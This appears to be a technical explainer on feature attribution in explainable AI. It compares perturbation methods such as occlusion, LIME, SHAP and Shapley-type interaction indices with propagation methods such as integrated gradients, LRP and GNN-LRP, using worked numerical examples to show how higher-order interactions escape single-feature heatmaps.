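# Perturbation-based and propagation-based explanations beyond single-feature heatmaps

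## What do the two families do, and what can a heatmap not show?

Perturbation-based and propagation-based explanations are two families of techniques in explainable artificial intelligence, which studies why trained models produce the outputs they do. Both take a trained model and one input, and score parts of the input by how much they contributed to the output. Perturbation-based methods get the scores by altering the input and running the model again, while propagation-based methods pass the output backwards through the layers of the network. In the most common form of either, each part gets exactly one score, and software displays the scores as a heatmap, with colours over the image, sentence or molecule. Heatmaps are easy to read, but one score per part cannot show what two parts do together, and newer work in both families tries to overcome that limit.

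The model is a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns a number f(x), such as the evidence that a film review is positive or the predicted energy of a molecule. A classifier with many classes returns one number per class, and an explanation concerns one of them. A feature is whatever unit the explanation scores, such as a word, an image patch or an atom, and its score is called its attribution. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The network predicted low strength for one sample. According to the attributions, a low cement content and a below-average age lowered the prediction, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset them. This explanation is local, meaning that it covers only this prediction, and low predicted strength in another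 sample may have other causes.

### Altering the input

To mask a feature is to delete it or to put a neutral stand-in, the baseline, in its place: grey for an image patch, zero for a number. The simplest perturbation method, occlusion, masks one feature at a time and records the drop in output:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with i masked)

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to test whether an image classifier located the object or just used its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and monitored the output. Each position of the square requires one run of the model, so practitioners usually mask patches instead of single pixels. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) mentions patches of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels, which divide the number of runs by the area of the patch and make the heatmap coarser by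 the same factor.

LIME, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, masks many features at once. It generates randomly masked versions of the input, often thousands, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original, and uses the function's coefficients as the attributions. This simple stand-in for the model is called a surrogate. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and his co-authors also note that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

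SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature masked, and unmask them one by one in some order. Each step changes the output, and the feature just added gets that change as its credit. The credit usually depends on which features were there already, so the Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

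φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define v(S) as the model's expected output given only the features in S. A simpler choice is to set the absent features to a fixed baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the numbers sum correctly, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. Because an exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ sets, their Kernel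 SHAP method fits a linear surrogate to a sample of masked inputs, much as LIME does. It uses weights that would yield the exact Shapley values if every mask were included.

### Tracing the output backwards

Gradient times input needs the least computation of the propagation methods. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and it comes from a backward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation also used to train neural networks. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The method therefore approximates occlusion with a zero baseline.

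The guess fails where the model is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature case in which the output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although without it the output would have been 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline b to the input:

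IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b) dα

In the flat example, with the baseline at zero, this gives the correct score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a rule for dividing relevance among neurons. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. LRP gives the output neuron a relevance equal to f(x), then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the input features. If a neuron has 8 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed to its activation in a ratio of 3 to 1, they receive 6 and 2. Other rules divide relevance differently, for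 example by favouring positive contributions. The choice of rule matters because, as Samek and colleagues show, applying the basic rule at every layer gives exactly gradient times input in a network of rectified linear units (neurons that output zero for any negative sum) without bias terms.

Sources differ on whether gradients and LRP belong to the same family. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classes integrated gradients separately as a path-based method, and integrated gradients does evaluate the model at altered inputs along a line. *Propagation-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), a university lecture, groups gradients and LRP together. So does *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), which calls the family "backpropagation-based". Below, "propagation" includes gradient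 methods because they also use a backward pass.

### What each family needs from the model

A perturbation method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on decision trees, networks whose code is secret, and models that someone else runs behind an online service. Propagation methods need access to the model's internals. Gradient methods require a differentiable model, and LRP requires known layers with a suitable rule for each. Covert and Lee note that LRP does not automatically support residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers) and that it needs an extension for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

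In return, propagation is fast. On VGG-16, an image-recognition network, Samek and colleagues obtained 204 explanations per second with LRP, 5.8 with integrated gradients and 2.4 with occlusion, even with coarse occlusion patches of 32 × 32 pixels.

An explanation that uses a network's internals can also depend on more than the function the network computes. Two networks with different wiring can compute the same function. Perturbation methods and integrated gradients give both networks the same scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair for which LRP gives different scores. They consider this a defect because the scores then vary with details that never affect the output. That objection is fair if you care only about the model's behaviour, but the difference is less clearly a fault if you want to know how this particular network reaches its answer.

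### Two models with the same heatmap

Now take two models with two features each, f = 2·x₁·x₂ and g = x₁ + x₂, and the input (1, 1). Both models output 2. In f, neither feature achieves anything without the other. In g, each contributes 1 whatever the other does. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley calculation has only two orders to average over:

| Order of adding the features | Credit to x₁ and x₂ in f = 2·x₁·x₂ | Credit to x₁ and x₂ in g = x₁ + x₂ |
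|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The heatmaps are identical, although f consists only of an interaction and g contains none. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for, which is 2 for f and 0 for g.

Better sampling or a different formula would not help here. Many attribution methods satisfy conservation (also called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy), which means that the attributions add up to the model's output, or to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. Any method that conserves the output and treats interchangeable features alike has to split 2 into 1 and 1. Integrated gradients therefore also gives 1 and 1 for both models.

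Methods without conservation avoid the coincidence, but this doesn't help much. Occlusion gives f the scores 2 and 2, since masking either feature removes the whole output, and gradient times input gives the same scores. These add up to 4, twice the model's output, so an attentive reader could tell that f is not additive. But occlusion gives the same scores for 2·x₁ + 2·x₂, which has no interaction. The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that for the product x₁·x₂, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) makes integrated gradients give all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ changes. Both results are correct for the baseline they use, but neither shows the interaction.

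*H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a method for finding interacting sets of pixels, says that attribution methods ignore interactions. That is slightly too strong for Shapley values. According to *NObSP* (2026), SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved and adds the shares to their individual effects. The score therefore includes the interaction, but the reader can't tell how much of the score comes from it. For example, each feature scores 1 in both f and g, but that 1 comes entirely from the interaction in f and not at all from an interaction in g.

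This happens in fitted models as well as in toy ones. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the other features of the same input. Oh then labelled each feature, for example as "standalone" if the two effects matched, "amplified" if the context strengthened the effect, or "redundant" if the other features already accounted for it. On eight tabular datasets and six types of model, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. That percentage depends on the thresholds Oh chose for what counts as a relevant effect, but it would have to be much lower for the problem to be negligible. In a model of medical insurance costs, a single score for smoking merges the large effect smoking had by itself with an interaction component that changed sign at a body-mass index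 of 30.

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they already acknowledged at the end of their paper that they had not addressed the interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

### Order, sets and sequences

The order of an attribution is the number of features it scores jointly. A heatmap is first-order because it scores each feature separately. A second-order explanation also scores pairs. It could give the pair a score of 2 and each single feature 0 for f, and the pair 0 and each single feature 1 for g. Both explanations still add up to 2, so conservation carries over to higher orders, but they now distinguish the two models. Higher-order explanations can also score triples and larger groups.

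Such a group can be a set or a sequence, and *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing methods by which of the two they use. The order of the features matters in a sequence but not in a set, and a sequence can include the same feature more than once. Order is important when influence has a direction. In a model of how a disease spreads, for example, a chain from person A to person B is a different event from a chain from B to A. Two features, A and B, form eight sequences of length three, from AAA to BBB, and six of them involve both features. Adding up the scores of those six gives one score for the set {A, B}, but the six scores can't be recovered from the sum. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) does this kind of summing for models of gene activity in cells. It passes relevance along ordered sequences, called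 walks, and then sums all walks that involve the same set of features.

One way to go beyond a single-feature heatmap is to score groups of features together. Schnake and colleagues applied ordinary LRP to a sentiment model that classed the sentence "That was not bad" as positive, and found that both "not" and "bad" received high scores. A reader who saw only that heatmap could well conclude that the model treats "bad" as a positive word. When they scored the words jointly, the pair had high relevance, and each word without the other had little.

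An explanation can also assign a score to a logical rule about which features are present and which are absent. Schnake and colleagues applied this to a model that recognises emotions in faces. For one photograph, the mouth without the eyes contributed more than the mouth and eyes together, so the model was apparently not using the face as a whole.

Both of these still explain the answer in terms of the input. A concept is a property that the network represents internally, such as "snout" in a network that recognises dogs, and a score for "snout" measures how much that property contributed to the answer "dog". A heatmap might colour the snout's pixels, but it would not show whether the network responded to a snout, the texture of fur or the dark spot of the nose.

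## How does a perturbation method attribute a group of features?

A perturbation method scores a group of features by running the model with the whole group present and again with only parts of it present. Let f(S), written v(S) in the Shapley formula above, be the masked output, which is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. An input with three features has eight such sets, from the empty set to the full input. A perturbation method computes all its scores for that input from the eight masked outputs.

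### Dividends

In this example, a sentiment model scores the phrase "not very good", and masking a word means deleting it. The outputs in this table are invented, and positive numbers mean positive sentiment.

| Words present | Masked output f(S) | Dividend D(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 3 |
| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −4 |
| very, good | 4 | 1 |
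| not, very, good | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last column holds the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from cooperative game theory. It is what remains of a set's output after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets. Schnake and colleagues write it directly in terms of masked outputs:

D(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself

If "not" and "good" acted separately, the model would output −1 + 3 = 2 for "not good". It outputs −2, so the pair has a dividend of −4. "Very" does nothing by itself but adds 1 to "good". For the full phrase, the dividends of the single words and pairs add up to −1 while the output is 0.5, which leaves a dividend of 1.5 for the three words together. "Very" softens the negation, making "not very good" milder than "not good".

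All the dividends add up to 0.5, the output for the full phrase, so conservation holds. It also holds for every smaller set of words, whose output is the sum of the dividends within it. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls the dividends the Möbius transform and points out that they can rebuild any table of masked outputs exactly, which a heatmap can't do. The Shapley value of a word is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every group it belongs to. "Not" therefore gets −1 − 4/2 + 1.5/3 = −2.5, and the same calculation gives 1 for "very" and 2 for "good". These three numbers also add up to 0.5, but they don't show the −4 separately, because it is split between the scores of "not" and "good".

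The number of dividends grows quickly with the number of words. Three words have seven, but 20 have more than a million. Fast estimators such as SPEX therefore search for the few large ones, and most other methods limit the group size, usually to pairs.

### Explanations that stop at pairs

An explanation limited to pairs cannot include the 1.5 that belongs to all three words. Dropping it would leave scores that add up to −1, although the model's output is positive. The method therefore has to distribute the 1.5 among the pairs and single words, and several ways of doing so are defensible.

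Four axioms guide the choice of formula. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal scores. The dummy axiom means that a feature with no effect on the model's output gets no interaction score. Efficiency means that conservation applies to all scores, including those of groups. For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. As Tsai and colleagues note, the axioms no longer determine a single formula once pairs have scores too. Each proposed formula, known as an interaction index, therefore adds an axiom or drops one.

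The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of two features over the contexts in which they can appear:

Δ(T) = f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T)

Here T is a set of other features that are present. For "not" and "good", Δ is −4 when "very" is absent and −2.5 when it is present, and the index gives the average, −3.25. The single words keep their Shapley values, which already add up to 0.5, so the total including pairs is −0.25 and efficiency fails. The index instead satisfies a recursive condition, under which the score of a pair equals the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent.

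Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. In a model with a single three-way term worth c, it gives c/2 to each of the three pairs, or 1.5c in total. Their index restores efficiency. At order 2, it gives each single feature its dividend and splits every larger dividend equally among the pairs inside it. The pair "not" and "good" then receives −4 + 1.5/3 = −3.5. However, a single word's score depends only on the model's output for that word in isolation, so "very" gets 0 even though it raises the output whenever "good" is present.

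Tsai and colleagues approach the problem as curve fitting. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a linear surrogate to masked outputs, and Tsai and colleagues add a term for every pair:

g(S) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ, summed over the features and pairs in S

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf choose the coefficients of g that minimise the weighted squared error Σ μ(S) [f(S) − g(S)]² over all masks, where μ(S) is the weight of mask S. Faith-Shap uses the Kernel SHAP weights, which are infinite for the empty set and the full input. The fit must therefore be exact at both, which guarantees efficiency. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally. It generalises the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contribution over all sets, while the Shapley value averages it over all orders.

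| Index | not, very, good | not+good | Sum of all scores | Satisfies, besides linearity, symmetry and dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −2.5, 1, 2 | −3.25 | −0.25 | recursive condition |
| Banzhaf interaction | −2.625, 0.875, 1.875 | −3.25 | −0.625 | recursive condition, merging |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1, 0, 3 | −3.5 | 0.5 | efficiency, no higher-order effects in lower-order scores |
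| Faith-Shap | −1.25, −0.25, 2.75 | −3.25 | 0.5 | efficiency, best fit |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.375, −0.375, 2.625 | −3.25 | 0.125 | merging, best fit |

Merging means that if you treat two features as one, the combined feature scores the sum of the two. As a single feature, "not very" has a Banzhaf value of −1.75, which equals the sum of the Banzhaf values of its two words. Its Shapley value is also −1.75, but the Shapley values of the separate words add up to −1.5. Shapley scores can therefore depend on how the text is divided into features.

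The weighting affects how each index's error is spread over the eight masks. Faith-Shap matches the model on the empty and the full phrase and is off by 0.25 on the other six masks. Faith-Banzhaf, which also has a constant term of 0.1875, is off by 0.1875 on all eight. Shapley-Taylor is exact on five masks and off by 0.5 on the three with two words. These results do not prove that the best-fit indices are better explanations, because Tsai and colleagues define faithfulness as small squared error, and an index built to minimise that error will do well on it.

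Four of the indices agree on −3.25 only because the phrase is short. With more features, they can differ even in sign. Tsai and colleagues consider eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. The payoff is the number of people present, minus 0.1 for every pair, because some pairs work badly together. One would expect a score near 1 per person and near −0.1 per pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091, and Faith-Banzhaf gives 1.08 and −0.113. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 per person and +0.1 per pair, while the Shapley interaction index gives no interaction.

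Other examples favour Shapley-Taylor. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote of three features, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. No single feature produces a 1 on its own, so the result is all interaction, and Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each feature. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give every pair 0, and Faith-Shap assigns 1/3 to each single feature, as if the vote were a plain sum. The pairs get 0 because each has a dividend of 1, and both methods subtract 1 from it to account for the triple's dividend of −2. A score of zero in a capped explanation is thus weak evidence that two features do not interact.

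### What masking can attribute

Like the single-feature methods, all these indices work for any model that accepts masked inputs. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT language model that classified film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818. In a model that answers questions about a passage, Dhamdhere and colleagues found interactions between matching words, such as "percentage" in the question and "percent" in the passage.

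The groups can be of any kind. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, score sets of features chosen by the user, such as two regions of a photograph. PredDiff removes a set by averaging the model's output over plausible replacement values. For two sets Y and Z, it computes

joint effect = f(all) − f(all but Y) − f(all but Z) + f(all but Y and Z)

If deletion replaces the averaging, "not" and "good" have a joint effect of 0.5 − 4 + 1 + 0 = −2.5. This is the same difference Δ as before, computed only with everything else present. PredDiff therefore doesn't need to evaluate all subsets, and its computation grows only with the number of groups or pairs the user asks about. However, the scores of single features generally do not add up to the output. Blücher and colleagues applied PredDiff to a classifier of bird photographs and found that the strongest interactions were between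 the regions that mattered most individually, while randomly chosen regions rarely interacted.

Masking a feature also measures the effect of its absence. Masking "not" raises the phrase's score from 0.5 to 4, the sum of all dividends that do not involve "not". Schnake and colleagues build on this to give the absence of a feature its own score.

An interaction score depends on the scale of the model's output, so it is only meaningful together with that scale. Suppose a class has a probability of 0.2, and two independent pieces of evidence each double it, giving 0.4 with either and 0.8 with both. On the probability scale, the pair has an interaction of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2. On a logarithmic scale, it has none. Blücher and colleagues use logarithms for classifiers for this reason.

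### What an interaction score leaves open

Perturbation scores do not depend on a network's internal structure, so dividends cannot show whether a sentiment model stores "not good" as a fixed phrase or detects "good" first and reverses its sentiment in a later layer.

A negative interaction score also has more than one possible cause. In the example, "good" adds 3 by itself but lowers the output by 1 when "not" is present, so "not" reverses its effect. If a model instead outputs 4 for "superb" alone, 4 for "excellent" alone, and 4 for both together, that pair also has a dividend of −4, but here the words are redundant.

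Oh constructed a similar pair of cases to distinguish redundancy from gating, in which one feature switches another off. Both cases have two conditions that each hold half the time, and an absent feature is averaged over its possible values. The first model outputs 1 if either condition holds, and both hold in the input. The second outputs 1 only if both conditions hold, and only the first holds in the input.

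| | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, both hold | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Both needed, only the first holds | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the first model, the features substitute for each other, while in the second, the unmet condition cancels the first feature's effect. Oh tried to identify the cause from the first feature's own score and its interaction score, but this method never distinguished the two cases for any of the three types of fitted model.

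The missing information is in the other columns. The second feature raises the output by 0.25 in the first model and lowers it by 0.25 in the second. Once Oh supplied the sign of this effect, accuracy rose to 99% for redundant features and 75% for gated ones. Oh's own method checks whether all the remaining features together can reproduce the lost effect, so it does not require identifying the partner feature. It reached 74% and 76%, respectively. An interaction score is therefore ambiguous when read alone, but listing the single-feature scores next to it can often resolve the ambiguity, at least when only two features are involved.

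### Inputs unlike the training data

The most serious objection to perturbation methods is that masking creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Adding grey squares to a photograph produces a strange new image rather than just removing information, so the model's response may have little to do with what the squares cover.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show this with a network that detects tumours in brain scans. The network correctly classified one scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when the central patches most likely to contain the tumour stayed in view. Any score computed from such outputs mixes the importance of a patch with the model's response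 to black squares. Interaction scores are especially vulnerable, because if the push towards "healthy" grows unevenly with the number of black patches, every pair of patches gets a nonzero dividend, including pairs that the model never combines.

Audio has the same problem. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers on 1,100 clips and looked for a neutral way to mask a sound. Replacing a whole clip with zeros made "Silence" the top class for two of the classifiers and "Music" for the third. Random noise mostly produced "White noise" or "Static". Filling each frequency with its average level made "Mains hum" one classifier's top class for 857 of the clips.

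They also partially masked clips and tracked the scores of all 527 sound classes. If masking only removed information evenly, the scores would move in a straight line from the fully masked output to the original. Instead, the sideways part of the movement was 41–77% as long as the whole movement. Some sideways movement is legitimate, so these percentages are not error rates.

If a clip contains a barking dog and rain, and the mask hides only the rain, the scores of the two classes should not change together. But a method that tracks only one class's score cannot distinguish the effect of hiding the rain from the effect of the filler that replaces it.

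The choice of baseline affects the measured interaction even when the masked inputs look ordinary. Take the earlier model f = 2·x₁·x₂ and the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the interaction is 2. With (1, 0) it is 0, because masking x₁ changes nothing, and with (2, 0) it is −2. As with heatmaps, each result is correct for its own baseline. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a common compromise: averaging over many baselines drawn from the data. The result then doesn't depend on one arbitrary baseline, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel out in the average.

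Some indices are more exposed to unnatural inputs than others. In a 20-word review, the dividend of a pair depends on four inputs of at most two words each, which are about as unnatural as inputs can be. Shapley-Taylor scores below the top order have the same weakness. The joint effect in PredDiff is less exposed because its inputs lack at most the two groups being measured.

### Replies to the objection

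**Conditional sampling** replaces absent features with values that fit the ones still present. In PredDiff, Blücher and colleagues use a second model to supply these values. The masked inputs then resemble real data, but correlations in the data can affect the explanation. Suppose a credit model uses income in dollars and ignores a second column with the same income in euros. If only the euro column is present, conditional sampling fills in the correct dollar amount, and the model makes its full prediction. The two columns therefore get equal attribution, and their interaction is negative. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the Shapley-Taylor index is guaranteed to give an unused feature zero attribution under marginal sampling, which draws replacements without regard to the features present, but not under conditional sampling.

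To keep correlations out of the interaction scores of classifiers, Blücher and colleagues draw two sets of replacements and swap parts between them, accepting that this makes the inputs slightly unrealistic again. In Oh's test with two strongly correlated features, conditional sampling made the method worse at finding the pair that actually interacted. Marginal sampling is the safer choice for interactions when the question is what the model computes, despite its odd inputs. Conditional sampling suits the question of what the features reveal about the prediction, given how they occur together in the data.

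**Inpainting** uses a generative model to fill a masked region with realistic content, such as healthy tissue in place of a tumour. This avoids grey squares, but Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can introduce its own artefacts. Blücher and colleagues add that a single filled-in image may be unreliable because it is only one sample of what could have been there.

Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's output. They train a small linear layer on top of the unchanged model to make its prediction for a masked input match its prediction for the full input. On the brain scans, this improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP, as measured by whether the top-ranked features were enough to maintain the prediction. The correction takes little compute and needs only the model's outputs. However, the explanation then describes the corrected model rather than the original. The training target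 is also debatable, because a prediction should change when the mask covers the tumour.

**Changing the weights** leaves the masked inputs as they are but reduces the influence of unlikely ones. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes one version, which multiplies each masked output by the probability density of the masked input. The drawback is that the weighted outputs vary even when the model's output is constant, so features can receive credit for how common their values are.

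A simpler version gives lightly masked inputs more weight in the fit. It keeps each feature with probability p and weights each mask by how often it would occur. At p = 0.5 this is Faith-Banzhaf. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses higher values for models that match images with captions. For "not very good", p = 0.8 gives the full phrase a weight of 0.512 and the empty one 0.008. The score of "not+good" changes from −3.25 at p = 0.5 to −2.8. It approaches −2.5 as p goes to 1, which is the interaction when "very" is present, and −4 as p goes to 0, which is the dividend. With a high p, the score is therefore a narrower measure that mostly reflects how the words interact in nearly complete phrases.

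Whether LIME or Kernel SHAP better avoids the worst distortions depends on the model. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias varies strongly with the share of features masked. In the audio tests, sideways movement in one classifier generally shrank as more of the clip remained, which suits LIME because it gives lightly masked inputs more weight. In the other two classifiers, the movement peaked when about half the clip was masked, which favors Kernel SHAP because it gives such masks the least weight.

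## How does a propagation method attribute a group of features?

A propagation method scores a group of features by recording the routes that relevance takes through the network. Ordinary LRP adds up all the relevance that reaches a neuron and discards where it came from, so each feature gets a single score. A method that keeps these amounts separate gets a score for each route, and adding the scores of the routes that involve the same features gives a score for the group.

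### The rule for one layer

Suppose that neuron k has received relevance R_k, and that the neurons j in the layer below feed it through weights w_jk. With a_j as the activation of neuron j, the γ rule of LRP is

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_j a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) ] × R_k

Here w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The user chooses γ, which must be zero or more, and a larger γ favours positive contributions. Take a neuron with relevance 2 whose two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to its activation. With γ = 0 the inputs receive scores of 3 and −1, with γ = 1 they receive 2.4 and −0.4, and as γ grows the scores approach 2 and 0. The scores sum to 2 in every case because the rule conserves relevance as long as the neurons have no bias terms.

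At γ = 0, the rule gives gradient times input, which is noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, in which the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself. A positive γ smooths the gradient without extra passes through the network.

### From layers to walks

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle et al., 2020) extended LRP to groups of features with a method called GNN-LRP. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes. Each layer computes a new value for every node from the values of its neighbours and usually its own. A walk is a starting node followed by one node per layer. The walk ABB, for example, starts at node A, moves to B in the first layer and stays there in the second.

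GNN-LRP nests the rule for one layer. It shares the output among the nodes of the top layer, picks one node L, and shares only L's relevance among the nodes below. It then picks a node K there, shares only the part that came to K from L, and continues down to the input:

R(j, K, L, …) = Σ_(k in K) [ λ_JK a_j ŵ_jk / Σ_J Σ_(j in J) λ_JK a_j ŵ_jk ] × R(k, L, …)

In this formula, λ_JK is the strength of the connection from node J to node K, j and k are neurons in J and K, respectively, and ŵ stands for w + γw⁺. Ordinary LRP sums over all neurons k in the upper layer, whereas GNN-LRP sums only over those in K.

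In an example network with two nodes, node A has input 1 and node B has input 2. There are two linear layers, and every connection has strength 1, including the connection from each node to itself. Both nodes hold 1 + 2 = 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second, and the output is their sum, 12. On the way back, each top node receives 6 of the 12 and passes 3 to each middle node. Each portion of 3 then splits into 1 for A's input and 2 for B's.

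| Walk (input, middle, top) | Relevance | Nodes involved |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1 | A |
| AAB | 1 | A and B |
| ABA | 1 | A and B |
| ABB | 1 | A and B |
| BAA | 2 | A and B |
| BAB | 2 | A and B |
| BBA | 2 | A and B |
| BBB | 2 | B |

Node A alone gets 1, node B alone gets 2, and the pair gets 9, for a total of 12. Ordinary LRP would score A as 4 and B as 8, the sums of the walks that start at each node. That heatmap doesn't show that 3 of A's 4 units and 6 of B's 8 passed through the other node.

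The 9 equals the pair's dividend if masking a node also removes its connections. The network then outputs 1 with only A, 2 with only B, and 12 with both. If masking only sets a node's input to zero and keeps its connections, the single-node outputs are 4 and 8, which add up to 12, so the dividend is 0. The network is linear in its inputs, and the interaction comes entirely from the connections, which are multiplied together. A walk score therefore applies to the nodes together with their connections, and it is comparable to a masking score only if the mask removes the connections too.

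### The Taylor expansion behind the walks

A Taylor expansion rewrites a function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at a reference point. First-order terms contain one variable each, second-order terms contain products of two, and so on. GNN-LRP's derivation uses the connection strengths λ as the variables because the graph is the real input and enters the network at every layer.

The derivation requires the parts of the network that process the collected values to be piecewise linear (made up of straight pieces, as with rectified linear units, or ReLUs) and positively homogeneous. Positively homogeneous means that multiplying a part's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, which rules out bias terms. In a network with T layers, multiplying all connection strengths by s then multiplies the output by sᵀ. In the two-layer example, halving every connection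 reduces the output from 12 to 3.

Around any given input, such a network is a polynomial in which every term multiplies exactly T connection strengths. Schnake and colleagues expand it at a reference point where all connections are scaled almost to zero. The terms of order below T vanish because they still contain factors close to zero, and those above T vanish because a polynomial of degree T has no higher derivatives. Only terms of order T are left:

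f = Σ_B R_B, where R_B = (1/α_B!) × ∂ᵀf/(∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) × λ₁ × … × λ_T

Each B is an unordered collection of T connections, and α_B! corrects for connections that occur more than once. In the example, the collection containing A→B and B→A has a score of 3. The walk scores divide this into 1 for ABA and 2 for BAB, so they also show in which layer each connection mattered.

Computing derivatives of order T directly is impractical for a deep network. The paper proves that nested steps of gradient times input give the same result. This takes one pass per walk, although faster summation methods exist. The nested version is GNN-LRP with γ = 0, the only setting for which the expansion is exact. With a positive γ, the scores still add up to the output if there are no biases, but they are no longer the Taylor terms of the whole network. Their justification is then deep Taylor decomposition, an approximation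 at each layer that treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor that is roughly constant nearby.

Schnake and colleagues tried the method on a network that distinguishes two kinds of randomly grown graphs. The walks that passed through or stayed in a highly connected node contributed most. A node heatmap also highlighted important nodes, but it could not show whether they mattered on their own or through their neighbours.

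### Attributing pairs

Methods for pairs do not need to track whole walks. Integrated Hessians, introduced by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applies integrated gradients twice. The integrated-gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so a second application can attribute that score to feature j. For two different features, this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ evaluated at b + αβ(x − b) dα dβ

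The score of a feature with itself, Γᵢᵢ, has an additional term with the first derivative. All the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the feature's main effect, because it equals the feature's integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with all other features.

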